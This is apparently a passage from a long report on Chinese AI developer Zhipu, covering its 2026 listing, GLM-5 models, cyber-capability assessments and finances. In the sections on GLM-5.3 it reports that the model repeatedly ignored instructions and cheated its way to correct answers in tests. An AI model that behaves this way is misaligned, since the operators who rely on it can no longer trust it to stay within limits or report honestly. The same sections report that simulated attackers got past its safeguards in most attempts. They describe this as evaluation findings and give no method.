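Zhipu planned to spend 70% of the net proceeds on research into general-purpose models, according to the broker uSMART. The amounts in the prospectus are:

| Purpose | Share | HK$ million |
|---|---|---|
| Research on general-purpose models | 70% | 2,921.4 |
| Improving the platform through which it sells its models | 10% | 417.3 |
| Business partners and strategic investments | 10% | 417.3 |
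| Working capital and general purposes | 10% | 417.3 |

Caixin reports that the offering's research money was meant for 2026 to 2028. That money, about RMB 2.65 billion, would have paid for only ten months of research at the 2025 rate. The offering could not fund three years of model development, but as a listed company Zhipu could sell more shares later.

### The risks Zhipu disclosed

Companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so a risk's inclusion is little evidence of how likely it is. The risks Zhipu lists range from leases without proper paperwork to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the goal of its research, cannot be built. The company divides progress towards AGI into five stages and warns that it may never reach the last two, which it calls self-perception and consciousness.

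The more immediate commercial risks are competition, dependence on outside computing suppliers and the loss of key scientists. Zhipu expected the industry to shrink quickly to a few leading developers, and acknowledged that competitors might have more money and pay less for computing. Caixin reported that two of the other "tigers", Baichuan and 01.AI, had already moved away from large general-purpose models towards products for particular industries.

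Chinese regulation poses a different kind of risk because the government is also a customer of Zhipu and, through local funds, a shareholder. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, providers are responsible for content as if they had produced it, and must handle personal information and training data lawfully. Zhipu warned that regulators might add requirements or find its existing precautions inadequate.

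Training data may be the hardest part to get right. Zhipu takes data from vendors, public websites and public datasets, and said it could not guarantee that all its suppliers had obtained their data lawfully or that it could remove all personal details. Any developer that trains on much of the internet has this problem, and a Chinese regulator could use it against almost any of them. This gives the state some power over Zhipu that does not depend on owning shares.

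Officials could also classify Zhipu's platform as critical information infrastructure, a legal category for systems whose failure could endanger national security or public welfare. They had not done so by December 2025. If they did, Zhipu would need a security review before buying network products or services that might affect national security, which could delay purchases, particularly of foreign technology. The classification becomes more plausible as more ministries and banks rely on Zhipu's models.

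Zhipu has to file with the CSRC when it raises more capital abroad, so Beijing still has a say in its funding after the listing. Like other Chinese companies that list abroad, it must also protect state secrets when dealing with bankers, lawyers and auditors. This could limit what Zhipu tells investors about sensitive government contracts, though there is no evidence that it withheld anything for this reason.

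Reducing the risk from Chinese regulation can increase the risk from US export controls, because working more closely with the state may please regulators in Beijing but increase suspicion in Washington.

### MiniMax, one day later

MiniMax, a Shanghai developer founded in 2021, listed on 9 January, the day after Zhipu. The Star's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI* (2026) called the two debuts a test for the whole Chinese industry. The companies had similar losses but very different customers. In the table, revenue shares are for the first half of 2025 at Zhipu and the first nine months at MiniMax:

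| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2024 | About $43 million | About $31 million |
| Loss in 2024 | About $410 million | $465 million |
| Main source of revenue | Systems on customers' premises, 85% | Consumer apps, about 70% |
| Revenue from outside mainland China | About 10%, not counting cloud sales | Over 70% |
| Place of incorporation | Beijing | Cayman Islands |

MiniMax's best-known apps are Talkie, in which people chat with invented characters, and Hailuo, which generates video. Most of MiniMax's revenue came from individuals abroad, while most of Zhipu's came from institutions in China. Zhipu's customers each paid more but took more work to win and serve. MiniMax's customers could leave at any time, and its apps exposed it to foreign copyright and child-safety rules that mattered less to Zhipu.

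MiniMax's reported loss overstates its spending more than Zhipu's does. Both companies had sold shares that investors could redeem, but MiniMax revalued its shares at their estimated market price. As the company became more valuable, its recorded debt to investors rose, which increased its loss. It lost $512 million in the first nine months of 2025, but only about $186 million after adjustments, or $21 million a month. Zhipu's adjusted loss in the first half of 2025 was about $41 million a month, roughly twice as much.

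MiniMax also had weaker ties to the state than Zhipu. Its largest outside shareholder was Alibaba and it had few government customers, although a Shanghai state investment company reportedly joined a funding round in 2025. MiniMax was not on the US Entity List when it went public. As a Chinese AI company, it was subject to the same content rules and CSRC filing requirement as Zhipu.

MiniMax's shares more than doubled on their first day, while Zhipu's rose 13% on theirs. Investors may have preferred MiniMax's foreign revenue, its lower spending or the absence of US restrictions, but one day's trading is not enough to tell which. Given MiniMax's success, a Chinese model developer probably did not need as much state investment as Zhipu had in order to go public. State money had mattered earlier, when it paid for the computing Zhipu used in the year before it listed.

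## 2026: the GLM-5 models and how outsiders assessed them

Zhipu released five main models in 2026, from GLM-5 in February to GLM-5.4 in November. Outside testers ranked them at or near the top of open-weight models and roughly four to seven months behind the best closed American ones. By August, Zhipu's models had become so good at finding security flaws in software that the company held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks.

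| Model | Release | Main change | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 12 February | 744 billion parameters, twice as many as GLM-4.5 | February, MIT licence |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April | More training for long coding tasks | April, MIT licence |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June | Input limit raised from about 200,000 tokens to a million | 16 June, MIT licence |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | More training in coding and computer security | By mid-September, licence close to MIT |
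| GLM-5.4 | 23 November | Runs some layers several times; accepts images | Not yet released on 25 November |

### How Zhipu and Tsinghua built GLM-5

GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token. The team, again from both Zhipu and Tsinghua, increased the number of experts from GLM-4.5's 160 to 256, but cut the number of layers to 80 so that chips holding different experts would exchange less data. They trained the model on 28.5 trillion tokens, up from 23 trillion. Multiplying active parameters by tokens gives about 55% more computation than GLM-4.5 needed, a modest increase for a model twice the size.

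Some of the extra text was computer code. Even after removing near-duplicates, the team had collected 28% more code. It also trained a filter, partly using Wikipedia entries, to pick out rare facts from web pages of middling or low quality.

The biggest change in design concerned attention, the step in which a model works out which earlier tokens matter to the current one. A standard model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. At 128,000 tokens, there are about 8 billion pairs to compare. GLM-5 uses a method developed by its competitor DeepSeek:

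1. A small component called an indexer quickly scores every earlier token for its likely relevance.
2. The model keeps the tokens with the highest scores.
3. It makes the full, expensive comparison only with those.

The team estimates in its technical report, *GLM-5*, that this method cuts the attention work on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. It added the method after the base model had finished its other training. The conversion took a short warm-up and 20 billion tokens of further training, whereas DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion.

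The team had tested methods that needed less computation on a model with 9 billion parameters. In the simplest, half the layers could use only the previous 4,096 tokens. The model's score on a test with very long texts fell from 75.3 to 6.5, and further training raised it only to 44.9. Choosing more carefully which layers to restrict raised the retrained score to 69.6. With DeepSeek's method, a different small model lost only 0.35 points at the same text length.

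The team calls DeepSeek's method "lossless by construction", which is too strong, because a model that skips most of a text can miss something it needs. With the method, GLM-5's base model improved from 79.7 to 86.0 on one long reading test but dropped from 66.3 to 63.0 on another.

Since the new attention method left quality about the same, GLM-5's better results must have come mainly from its size, data and later training. Reinforcement learning now had three rounds, covering reasoning, working as an agent and general tasks. Models tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, so the team also trained GLM-5 to learn from the versions produced by earlier rounds. It improved its training software, Slime, so that the chips generating attempts and the chips updating the model rarely had to wait for each other.

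Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave GLM-5 a score of 50 on its index of ten tests, up from 42 for GLM-4.7. GLM-5 was the first open-weight model to reach 50. The increase came from better results on agent tasks and factual questions, where it invented fewer answers. Zhipu judged GLM-5 comparable to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on eight tests that Zhipu chose itself.

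That judgement was probably generous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, reached a similar result only for GLM-5.2, released four months after GLM-5. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model's overall ability as similar to GPT-5.2's. CAISI used different tests, so the two findings do not strictly conflict.

### GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2: longer tasks

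GLM-5.1 was GLM-5 with more training. According to TechBriefly (2026), it could work on one coding task for up to eight hours, planning, testing and correcting its own code. It scored 58.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, ahead of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In a demonstration by Zhipu, GLM-5.1 spent eight hours building an imitation Linux desktop that runs in a web browser, with a file browser, a terminal and games. Zhipu had put the model in a loop that made it review its work after each round and identify what was missing, so it kept working that long partly because of the software around it. The Decoder, a German technology news site, found GLM-5.1 strong at coding but weaker at reasoning.

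GLM-5.2 could take in a million tokens, enough for a large software project, and write up to 128,000. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an AI newsletter article, it ranked first among open models and third among all models then available on Artificial Analysis's index. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* that no Chinese model had previously reached the top three on a major benchmark. Matt Velloso, a former vice-president at Meta and Google DeepMind, used GLM-5.2 all day and called it the first open model good enough for daily work.

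GLM-5.2 had one fewer competitor for its third place if the ranking covered only models that people could use that week, because Anthropic had withdrawn its best public model, Claude Fable 5, the day before GLM-5.2 came out. A steadier measure comes from CAISI, which found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI put it about six months behind the American frontier overall and four months behind in cyber ability, based on the release dates of the American models that GLM-5.2 matched.

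### Washington and the June dispute

In a White House memorandum on 23 April, the US government accused foreign developers of running secret campaigns to distil American models. It said the resulting copies appear to match the originals on selected tests but do not perform as well overall. The next day, Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, citing GLM-5.1's skill at computer security.

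On Friday 12 June, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two leading models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Quartz reports that the government acted on national security grounds after someone allegedly bypassed a model's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, arguing that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things.

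Zhipu made GLM-5.2 available the next day and promised to release the weights within the week, without access restrictions. It said in its announcement that advanced intelligence should not "be withdrawn at any time". The order gave Zhipu an excellent sales argument. A company in Germany or India that had built a product on Fable 5 had just lost access to it because of a decision in Washington, but it could keep a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 indefinitely. Zhipu cannot have developed GLM-5.2 in response to the order, because the model must have taken months to train.

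The argument doesn't apply to Zhipu's own cloud service, which Zhipu could withdraw as easily as Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5. Zhipu also became more cautious about releasing weights later in the year, delaying those of GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 for safety work.

GLM-5.2 intensified a debate in Washington over how to prepare for AI-driven cyberattacks. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just warned that AI models would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), infighting in the US government and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

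### GLM-5.3's security skills

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to SemiAnalysis, an AI computing research firm. Its gains therefore came from later training, in which Zhipu had made reinforcement learning more than twice as fast. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. At launch, Zhipu had described the model's security skills as "emergent", which usually means that a model picked up an ability without being trained for it.

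Zhipu compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported these scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding security flaws and confirming them | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench: turning known flaws into working attacks | 54.4 | 78.0 |

GLM-5 had scored only 43.2% on CyberGym six months earlier. The gap on ExploitBench matters more for judging the danger, because an attacker who finds a flaw still has to exploit it. According to noze's commentary on the release, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu ran its tests inside Claude Code at the model's highest effort setting and without web access. The lack of web access is reassuring because the model could not look up published attacks.

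At first, Zhipu let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3's full abilities, in controlled environments, while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another newsletter article, contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of cyberattacks.

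CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September and rated it the most capable open-weight model in this field. GLM-5.2 had held that position in June, but Kimi K3, from Zhipu's competitor Moonshot AI, overtook it later that summer. In its report on Kimi K3, CAISI used ExploitBench, which divides building an attack into stages, and counted the tasks in which each model reached each stage. This is more informative than a pass-or-fail score because a model that completes most of an attack can still save a human attacker a lot of time.

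CAISI is not a neutral party, because it is part of NIST, the standards agency in the US Commerce Department, which also runs the Entity List. But its findings were often favourable to Zhipu. In July, NIST (2026) noted that GLM-5.2 appeared harder to trick into breaking its rules than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic published its own study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) examined whether the model could build complete attacks without human help and how well its safeguards prevented misuse. They found that it could build such attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so in April.

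Simulated attackers using simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models that had their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but acknowledged that defenders could also use the model to secure their systems.

Anthropic competes directly with Zhipu for programmers, and Zhipu charges much less. Anthropic also keeps its weights private, and three months earlier the US government had restricted its best models over an alleged failure of their safeguards. A study that found a cheap open-weight rival more dangerous than Claude therefore served Anthropic's interests well. Anthropic chose the attacks and ran the tests on both companies' models.

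Tests by Irregular, a security research firm, also support the finding about GLM-5.3's abilities. The model completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the firm's best result from an openly available model. "At least once" is a low bar, since a model could fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

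Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, published its own test results on 30 October. It found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

In separate tests, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the model as cheating to get results. This could trouble defenders more than attackers, because a company that lets a model search its network for weaknesses needs it to stay within set limits, while a criminal may not care whether it does.

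The percentages for GLM-5.3's safeguards come from Anthropic alone, but NIST had already made the broader point that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists trick questions.

### Why nobody can recall the weights

If someone finds a way to misuse a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer can block the request, close the account or replace the model the same day. Zhipu can do none of this for downloaded weights, which run without contacting the company, and releasing a safer GLM-5.3 would not replace the copies people already have.

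Zhipu could try to enforce a licence in court, but someone planning a cyberattack is unlikely to worry about breach of contract. Zhipu therefore has to make all its useful decisions before release. A two-week delay gives it time to strengthen the model's refusals and gives its partners time to fix flaws found with the model. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave selected defenders a longer head start, helping them find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the months before GLM-5.3 appeared.

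An analyst at the security firm Halcyon told Axios in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that criminals could run GLM-5.2 themselves to write phishing emails and fraud scripts, where they had previously bought special models or stolen access from other criminals. Another researcher was less alarmed, saying that much of the AI-written attack code found in real use was not very good and that few criminals had the skill to use these models on a large scale.

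There is also a good case for openness. A hospital or a small software company can use GLM-5.3 to check its own code for flaws without sending that code to anyone. It doesn't need Anthropic or OpenAI to accept it as a trusted partner, and no government can switch the model off. Outside researchers can also examine released weights much more freely than a model they reach through a company's servers. These benefits probably outweigh the risks for everyday programming, but the balance is harder to judge for building attacks, because a defender has to repair and update every affected system while an attacker needs only one that nobody has updated.

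How much time defenders have depends on how far open models trail closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on individual hacking skills at four levels of difficulty, and also tests models on complete attacks against simulated networks. It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a note from the research organisation Epoch AI, Barry reported that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The two estimates come from different tests, so the higher figure for the newer model doesn't mean that the gap widened.

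### A licence for large hosts

GLM-5.3 departed from Zhipu's practice of using the plain MIT licence. Its licence requires very large companies to get Zhipu's permission for some uses of the model. According to noze, this means the model does not meet the standard definition of open source, although the threshold is too high for any European company of normal size to reach. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters, still has the MIT licence.

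The clause probably targets the giant cloud companies, which could otherwise host GLM-5.3 and pay Zhipu nothing. By early October, Amazon's Bedrock service was offering the model and sharing revenue with Zhipu based on usage, according to a headline in the Chinese business newspaper 第一财经. There is no evidence that the clause led to this deal, but it would have strengthened Zhipu's negotiating position.

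### ZCode and data retention

Zhipu launched its own programming tool, ZCode, on 1 July. ZCode is a harness, software that lets a model carry out a job on its own by passing it files, running its commands and returning the results. Before ZCode, many of Zhipu's subscribers had used GLM inside Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, which left Zhipu dependent on a competitor's product.

Zhipu launched ZCode as Anthropic removed hidden code that had tracked Chinese users of Claude Code, according to *Zhipu AI's new tool turns GLM-5.2 into agent amid Anthropic rivalry* (Shen, 2026). Zhipu offered new users 5 million free tokens and raised existing subscribers' allowances by 50%. Six weeks later, it still used Claude Code to evaluate GLM-5.3. This makes the scores easier to compare with those of other models, but they may not show how well GLM works in ZCode.

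In September Zhipu announced a "no data retention" option for its cloud platform, under which it does not store customers' requests or the model's answers after processing them. The state-owned newspaper China Daily, in *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026), called this one of the strictest privacy arrangements from a major Chinese provider. The option could win over banks and software companies that would otherwise insist on running a model on their own premises. Zhipu was already cutting back its on-premises business.

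Customers have to trust Zhipu to delete the data, because outsiders cannot easily check that it does. The data still passes through Zhipu's servers, so the option does not remove the export-licence problem for American programmers.

### GLM-5.4 against the American models

GLM-5.4 is Zhipu's first "loop transformer", a model that passes each token through some of its layers several times. If a model has 80 layers and runs the middle 40 three times, each token goes through 160 layers, but the computer needs to store only 80. The extra passes can improve the answer without adding parameters, but they require more computation. This design may suit Zhipu's Chinese chips, whose limited memory had been a problem. The American company Thinking Machines Lab had released a smaller model with the same kind of design three days earlier.

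Zhipu claimed that the design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, perform like a model with 2 to 3 trillion. 송 (2026) pointed out in *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐* that the supporting figures came only from a test model with 30 billion parameters. The figures are weak evidence for the claim because gains at that size often shrink in a larger model.

At first, only Coding Plan subscribers could use GLM-5.4, in ZCode and several other coding tools. According to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), Zhipu said it would open the model to other developers after a safety assessment and planned to release the weights "responsibly". Willison tried the model on the day of its release with his usual informal test, drawing a pelican on a bicycle, and found that it did about as well as GLM-5.3. The test reveals little about programming ability.

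GLM-5.3's rankings are a better guide to where Zhipu stands. Artificial Analysis gave the model 60 on its index in August, level with Kimi K3. KrASIA reported that it came second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, with an average rank of 4.50 against Fable's 2.88. GLM-5.3 was therefore close to the best American models in programming that summer, but the leading American companies have since released stronger ones.

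If GLM-5.4 is four to seven months behind, like its predecessors, it should be about as good as the American models of spring or early summer 2026. That would roughly fit a prediction by Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, that the company would probably have an open model to rival Fable before the end of the year. Zhipu has also said its next model will be considerably larger and out soon.

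## 2026: share sales, results and ownership after the listing

Zhipu raised about RMB 65 billion in 2026, nearly eight times the total from all its funding rounds before the listing. It needed the money because it was spending the proceeds of the January offering much faster than planned. A steep rise in its share price let it sell small stakes for very large sums.

### From installed models to cloud access

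Most of Zhipu's 2025 revenue still came from installing models on customers' computers. By the first half of 2026, cloud access brought in 86.5%. The figures are in millions of yuan:

| | 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 724.3 | 190.9 | 953.9 |
| – Cloud | 190.4 | 29.1 | 825.2 |
| – On-premise | 534.0 | 161.8 | 128.7 |
| Gross profit | 296.7 | 95.4 | 251.6 |
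| Gross margin | 41.0% | 50.0% | 26.4% |
| – Cloud | 18.9% | −0.4% | 24.6% |
| – On-premise | 48.8% | 59.1% | 37.9% |
| Research and development | 3,180.4 | 1,594.7 | 2,131.2 |
| Loss | 4,718.2 | 2,357.9 | 2,072.0 |
| Adjusted loss | 3,182.0 | 1,752.0 | 1,964.1 |

Zhipu's first-half loss shrank from 2025 to 2026 only because a non-cash charge for investors' redeemable shares fell from RMB 429.3 million to RMB 22.1 million. The charge fell because those shares became ordinary shares at the listing. The adjusted loss, which excludes the charge, rose 12%. Even so, Zhipu lost about 2.2 yuan for each yuan of revenue, compared with more than 12 a year earlier.

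The move to the cloud lowered the overall gross margin because cloud access has a lower margin than on-premise work. The new mix would have produced an overall margin of only about 8% if each business had kept its margin from the first half of 2025. Cloud access now earns four fifths of the gross profit, but the total gross profit would pay for only three weeks of research.

Zhipu also reports, in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, that each yuan it spent on computing brought in about 14 times as much cloud revenue as a year earlier. The increase was from a low base of two or three hundredths of a yuan in the first half of 2025, so the new figure is still only roughly a third of a yuan.

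On-premise customers tend to accept projects late in the year, so first-half figures somewhat overstate the shift to cloud. But if on-premise revenue in the second half of 2026 matches the RMB 372 million from a year earlier and cloud sales hold steady, on-premise work will still make up less than a quarter of the year's revenue.

Zhipu had already become less dependent on any single customer. According to Knowledge Atlas Technology, its largest customer accounted for 19% of revenue in 2024, and no customer accounted for more than 10% in 2025. The state's share of sales probably fell further in 2026, though Zhipu doesn't publish that figure.

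Big internet companies may have replaced the state as Zhipu's major customers. Zhipu said in March 2026 that nine of China's ten largest internet companies were among its users. Its ten biggest customers increased their daily use 98-fold between the start of the year and the end of August. Some of the internet companies, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, develop competing models and could stop buying from Zhipu once their own are good enough.

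Zhipu's deferred income, where it had recorded its government grants, rose from RMB 34.8 million to RMB 180.1 million during 2025. The year-end balance was still less than 6% of the year's research spending.

### Where the January money went

By the end of June, Zhipu had spent HK$4.59 billion of the HK$4.90 billion it raised, after costs, in the January offering. It had planned for the research portion, 70% of the total, to last until 2028.

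According to its accounts, Zhipu took in about RMB 4.4 billion from the offering and RMB 1.5 billion in additional bank loans during the half-year, but its cash grew by only RMB 1.7 billion. It therefore used about RMB 4.2 billion, or roughly RMB 700 million a month, more than twice the rate in the prospectus. Over a quarter of the total was an increase in advance payments, mainly for computing. Zhipu also spent some on acquisitions, including 60% of XCore Sigma, which develops AI infrastructure.

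At that rate, the RMB 4.0 billion in cash that Zhipu held at the end of June would have lasted less than six months. Zhipu also had RMB 5.24 billion of unused bank credit at the end of 2025, and had since drawn on some of it.

### A market value that rose 25-fold and fell back

Zhipu's market value rose much faster than its revenue, and then most of the gain disappeared:

| Date in 2026 | Share price (HK$) | Market value (US$ billion) |
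|---|---|---|
| 8 January, offer price | 116.20 | 6.6 |
| 8 January, close | 131.50 | 7.4 |
| 31 May | About 1,590 | 90.7 |
| 23 June | About 2,110 | 119 |
| 26 June, record high | 2,980 | 169 |
| 1 September, midday | 1,230 | 73 |
| 17 September, close | 740 | 46 |
| 9 October, close | 641.50 | 40 |
| 24 November, close | 319 | 20 |

Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026) gives the May and June values, and Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026) gives the record price. The Bamboo Works and Google Finance give the prices for 1 September and 9 October. The other values are the share price multiplied by the number of shares. After the June peak, the company's value fell to about US$62 billion in August.

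All these values are based on the Hong Kong price for every share, including those that holders could not sell. In June, investors could trade only about 17 million shares, or 4% of the company, because the cornerstone investors and pre-listing shareholders could not yet sell theirs.

The small number of tradable shares magnifies a rise in Zhipu's market value. Suppose a fund wants to spend HK$2 billion on the stock at HK$2,000 a share. It needs a million shares, about 6% of those that can be traded, and may have to offer more to find sellers. If the price reaches HK$2,200, the market value rises by HK$89 billion, because the new price applies to all 446 million shares. On 18 June the shares rose 26% to HK$2,094, according to Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)* (2026), adding HK$193 billion to the market value, nearly four times the company's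 value at the offer price.

The same effect works in reverse when owners want to sell. It also means the owners could never have collected the US$119 billion, since the tradable shares accounted for less than US$5 billion of it.

By late September investors could trade about 85 million shares, five times as many as in June, because the cornerstone investors' holding period had ended and Zhipu had sold new shares twice. The extra supply probably contributed to the share price's 89% fall from its peak, but a fall that large also means investors expect much less of the company. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half* (2026) mentions intensifying competition from Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot.

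The one-year ban on sales by pre-listing shareholders ends in January 2027. They could then start to sell another 178 million H shares, twice as many as can trade now, so investors who expect those sales have a reason to sell beforehand.

### The July placing

By July the share price had fallen well below its June peak but was still many times the offer price. On 9 July Zhipu agreed to place 19.78 million H shares at HK$1,588 each, 13% below the previous day's close (Knowledge Atlas Technology, *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate*, 2026). The sale raised HK$31.41 billion, or about US$4 billion, for 4.25% of the enlarged company.

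Baker McKenzie (2026), which advised CICC, the bank that arranged the sale, described it as the largest equity financing by a company listed under Chapter 18C. Linklaters (2026), Zhipu's law firm, called it by far the largest of the year in Asian technology and AI.

CICC had to find at least six professional, institutional or other investors with no connection to Zhipu. Zhipu did not name the buyers, so they could have included state-linked funds.

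Zhipu planned to use the money for research and computing (including repaying some loans), acquisitions and expansion, and general purposes, but did not allocate a set amount to each. It expected to spend everything by the end of 2027, which would mean spending about RMB 1.5 billion a month, twice its already high rate in the first half of the year.

The board could approve the placing without a new shareholder vote, because shareholders had authorised the board on 22 June to issue up to 20% more shares. The Chinese government also had less opportunity to intervene than before the listing, because the China Securities Regulatory Commission had to accept Zhipu's filing before the January offering, whereas Zhipu would report the placing to it only after issuing the shares.

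### Why Americans could buy in July

American institutions could take part in the July placing, although US rules had kept them out of the January offering. Zhipu was on the Entity List both times, but its H shares had begun trading in between, which probably explains the difference.

The US Treasury's rule exempts publicly traded securities if the buyer gets no more than the usual rights of a minority shareholder. In January, investors had to commit their money before any Zhipu shares traded on an exchange, whereas the new shares in July were of the same class as those already trading in Hong Kong. Zhipu did not state this reasoning, but it fits both decisions.

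A separate US law normally requires companies to register shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling them to Americans. Zhipu instead used Rule 144A, which allows unregistered sales to "qualified institutional buyers", generally institutions that invest at least US$100 million in securities. Ordinary Americans therefore could not take part in the placing, though they could buy the shares on the exchange.

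The American restrictions have a gap. An American who buys shares in a placing, unlike one who buys them on the exchange, gives money directly to Zhipu, which could spend it on the computing that the Commerce Department's export controls are meant to limit. It is not known whether any American institution bought shares in July, or how many.

### The September financing

Under the July agreement, Zhipu could not issue more shares until 11 September without CICC's consent, apart from shares for staff. On 13 September it announced another financing, worth about US$5 billion. This one had two parts, according to Yicai's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026):

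- A placing of 21,965,000 H shares at HK$714 raised HK$15.68 billion, or about US$2 billion. At least six independent investors bought them.
- Convertible bonds worth RMB 20.14 billion raised about US$3 billion. They pay no interest and fall due in 2027.

Zhipu sold 11% more shares than in July but raised half as much money. Dina (2026) noted in *Z.ai raises $5bn in Hong Kong including $3bn of zero-interest bonds* that the sale came only days after US agencies named the company in their warning about copied models. The shares fell as much as 10.5% on the next trading day, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI’s Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion* (2026), but partly recovered after Zhipu raised its forecast for annual recurring revenue.

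A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a set price, usually higher than the share price when the bond is sold. Lenders may accept no interest because they profit if the shares rise well above the set price. If the shares stay below it, the lenders will want their money back. By late November the shares were worth less than half of the September placing price, so unless they recover or the bond's terms are unusual, Zhipu will have to repay about US$3 billion in 2027. It owes a fixed amount in yuan but must pay in dollars, so a stronger yuan would increase the dollar repayment.

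About 60% of the September money is for research into new models and a "self-training" system, according to The Express Tribune's *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion from new share, convertible bond sales* (2026). In such a system, existing GLM models create exercises and data for training the next ones. Zhipu says its engineers still do much of this work. TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026) also lists computing infrastructure and work on Chinese chips as uses of the money.

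The year's financing was on a different scale from the private rounds:

| Source | Raised (RMB billion) | New shares (million) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight rounds before the listing | 8.4 | – |
| January offering, including extra shares issued in February | 4.5 | 43.0 |
| July placing | 27.2 | 19.8 |
| September placing | About 13.4 | 22.0 |
| September convertible bonds | 20.1 | None so far |

The three share sales raised about RMB 45 billion for shares that now make up 17.4% of the company. The ten state-linked funds had paid RMB 4.1 billion for 18% before the listing. They took more risk, since nobody knew then whether Zhipu could go public. But by autumn 2026, the company could raise more in one placing than all ten funds had invested, so it had much less reason to depend on city governments for cash.

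### Who owns Zhipu now

Each share sale reduced the earlier owners' percentages. The table assumes that the state-linked funds have neither bought nor sold since December 2025, and that the founders' group has done neither since July 2026:

| | December 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' group | 33.0% | 29.8% | 28.6% | 27.3% |
| Ten state-linked funds | 18.0% | 16.3% | 15.6% | 14.9% |
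| Other pre-listing investors | 49.0% | 44.2% | 42.3% | 40.4% |
| Shares sold in 2026 | – | 9.7% | 13.5% | 17.4% |

The founders' group owned 133,044,230 shares in July, the same number as at the listing. Its stake fell below the exchange's 30% threshold for control in February, when banks took up the extra shares, and Zhipu now calls the group the "single largest group of shareholders". Within the group, Liu Debing votes about 20.8% of the company's shares and Tang Jie 5.5%, if their holdings have not changed.

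The founders can still win most votes if other shareholders do not vote or disagree with one another. With 27.3%, they could pass an ordinary resolution alone if holders of less than about 55% of the shares voted, and block a merger if holders of less than about 82% did. They cannot easily buy enough shares to return to 30%, because Hong Kong's takeover rules would then normally require them to bid for the whole company.

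The state-linked funds have also lost voting power. Together with the founders, they had just over half of the votes in December 2025 and now have about 42%. A broader count of state-linked holders, including four less certain cases, comes to 17.5% instead of 14.9%. Both figures could be too low, because state-owned institutions may also have bought shares in Hong Kong.

The convertible bonds could further dilute all existing shareholders. At a conversion price of HK$714, for example, they would convert into about 33 million shares and reduce the founders' stake to 25.6%. A higher price would mean fewer new shares.

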